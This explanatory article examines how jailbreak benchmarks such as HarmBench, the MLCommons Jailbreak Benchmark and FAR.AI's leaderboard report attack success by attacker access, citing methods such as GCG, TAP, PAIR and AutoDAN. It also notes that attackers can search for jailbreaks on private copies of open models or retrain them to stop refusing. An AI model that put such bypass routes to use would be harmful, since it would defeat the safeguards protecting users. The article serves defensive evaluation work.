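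HarmBench also shows why a leaderboard should admit attacks with different access. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, which succeeded on 5.5% of requests against R2D2 and 32.5% against Llama 2 7B Chat. But TAP, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded on 60.8% against R2D2 and 9.3% against Llama 2. Someone with the weights can run both attacks. If a request counts as broken when either succeeds, the rate is at least 60.8% for R2D2 and at most 41.8% for Llama 2, so a leaderboard based on GCG alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

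### Testing public models with prompts alone

The consortium MLCommons has much narrower rules. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, the attacker sends one prompt, reads one reply and has no access to the weights or the system prompt. The testers sent each system 264 harmful requests unchanged, then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak methods and sent them again. The published results cover eleven methods. Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

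MLCommons classes three of the eight systems (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) as smaller models. The other five were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 points overall, but by about 21 points for the three smaller models. If all eight count equally, unsafe responses must have fallen slightly on average for the five larger ones.

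Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. MLCommons suggests that the models may have misinterpreted the rewritten prompts, or detected them as jailbreaks and refused, or that the automated judge may have failed to interpret disguised answers. The results don't show which explanation is right.

A model can have a lower unsafe rate under attack than on plain requests only because the 18.65% is an average over attack methods. An attacker whose jailbreak fails can go back to the plain request. If each request were scored by its worst result, including the result of the plain request, the unsafe rate could never fall below the rate for plain requests alone. The average also includes weak methods that an attacker would soon drop. The two most effective categories of attack averaged 35.7% and 32.8%, while several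 others were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

The absolute rates are also uncertain. On human-labelled responses, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe responses 37.9% of the time. The measured rate was far lower, at 18.65%, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark's responses must have been different, and the published error rates cannot correct the result.

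The threat model is hard to interpret because it assumes an attacker without access to the weights, yet anyone can download the weights of all eight models. MLCommons chose open models because it could control who kept copies of its secret prompts, and because the terms of closed services may forbid adversarial testing.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how readers use the figures. Many people use open models through a hosting company, as MLCommons did, and few of them will run a gradient attack. The prompt-only attacker is reasonable for estimating how often such users could get unsafe answers with jailbreaks found elsewhere. The benchmark is also useful preparation for testing closed services, which MLCommons plans to include in later versions.

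The figures are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, even through the hosted service, because that attacker could search for a prompt on a private copy of the model and then paste it into the service. Someone running their own copy could also retrain the model to stop refusing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This compares different models, so training and outside safeguards may account for part of the gap. Still, a company choosing among the eight models should treat a low unsafe rate as evidence about casual users only. To cover other attackers, MLCommons could add a second column for an attacker who has the weights, using the same requests and judge.

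A prompt-only rule also doesn't settle how attackers may prepare their prompts. MLCommons meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, but found after the test that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts. It kept the results and warned that they may overstate the rise for Qwen.

### Testing closed models with fixed prompts

Outside testers can attack a closed model only through its interface, but they still have to decide whether an attack may learn from the model's replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from four companies with a large set of prompts fixed in advance. They excluded methods that keep adjusting a prompt to a particular target, using either its replies or its internals, because running them for every request would have cost too much.

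*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. Among the four companies' newest models in July 2026, this cost varied more than a hundredfold. The search found no such jailbreak for two of the models, so the announcement gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for them. This is more informative than a success rate of 0% because readers can see how hard the testers looked.

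*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore better at exposing weak safeguards than at comparing strong ones.

Government testers have also reported how long it takes to find a jailbreak. According to Davies, the UK institute had found jailbreaks for every frontier system it had tested by December 2025, although for some models the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Those were earlier models, so the findings don't contradict FAR.AI's results, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model is secure because a search with fixed prompts found nothing.

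### One attack from each access level

Researchers can also run one attack for each level of access and keep the results separate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, from August 2026, does this for seven open models, with PAIR as the black-box attack, random search as the gray-box attack and AutoDAN as the white-box attack. It tests whether an ordinary system prompt, such as one that gives the model a personality, changes how often attacks succeed.

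A system prompt that made Llama-2-7B conscientious raised the success rate of random search from 2% to 58%, but it raised PAIR's by only 4 points and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Averaging the three attacks would have shown a rise of 20 points and hidden that nearly all of it came from random search.

With only one attack per access level, though, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the access or from the particular attack. The access labels also fit only the tests without an added system prompt. The researchers made each jailbreak without one and then reused it after adding one, so even the AutoDAN prompts were transferred to the altered model. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding a system prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to as low as 2%. The model may not have become any safer, because someone with the weights could rerun the search with the new system prompt in place.

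### A layout for both kinds of figure

A laboratory can report both results by access level and a per-example worst case. The invented classifier from earlier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack. The laboratory runs all four attacks on every image, with the same perturbation budget, and records which images each attack succeeds on. Its first table describes the attacks.

| Attack | What it uses | Effort per image | Robust accuracy | Images that only this attack broke |
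|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Parameters and gradients | 10 runs of 100 steps | 51.0% | 62 |
| Score-based | Confidence scores | 5,000 queries | 57.8% | 7 |
| Decision-based | Final labels | 10,000 queries | 61.2% | 2 |
| Transfer | Four public models | No queries | 71.4% | 1 |

The second table describes the attackers. For each attacker, the laboratory counts an image as broken if any attack available to that attacker broke it.

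| Assumed attacker | Attacks counted | Queries per image | Per-example worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can't send queries | Transfer | None | 71.4% |
| Outsider who sees labels | Transfer, decision-based | 10,000 | 59.8% |
| Outsider who sees scores | Transfer, decision-based, score-based | 15,000 | 56.0% |
| Attacker with the weights | All four | No limit | 49.8% |

The three black-box attacks together broke 290 images, leaving 560 correct (56.0%). Gradient descent broke 62 more, leaving 498 (49.8%). An operator can use the row that matches the service's interface, and someone designing a defence can compare it with others on the bottom row.

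The first table also shows a possible fault in the evaluation. Gradient descent alone left 510 images correctly classified, missing 12 that the black-box attacks broke. The score-based attack broke nine of those 12, including two that the decision-based attack also broke. Those nine images amount to 0.9 points, well above the 0.2 points that trigger AutoAttack's warning. The laboratory should look for a better gradient attack before publishing 49.8%.

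If the leaderboard then adds a rival classifier whose weights are secret, it should list "not run" for gradient descent and for the attacker with the weights, and leave both rows out of any average. It can still compare the two classifiers on the three rows for outside attackers if it uses the same images, budgets and substitute models for both.

For language models, the same layout would use harmful requests in place of images and attack success rates in place of robust accuracy. The laboratory would also have to state which judge it used and how many tries it allowed per request. It should include the plain request among every attacker's options, so that no model can appear safer under attack than without one.
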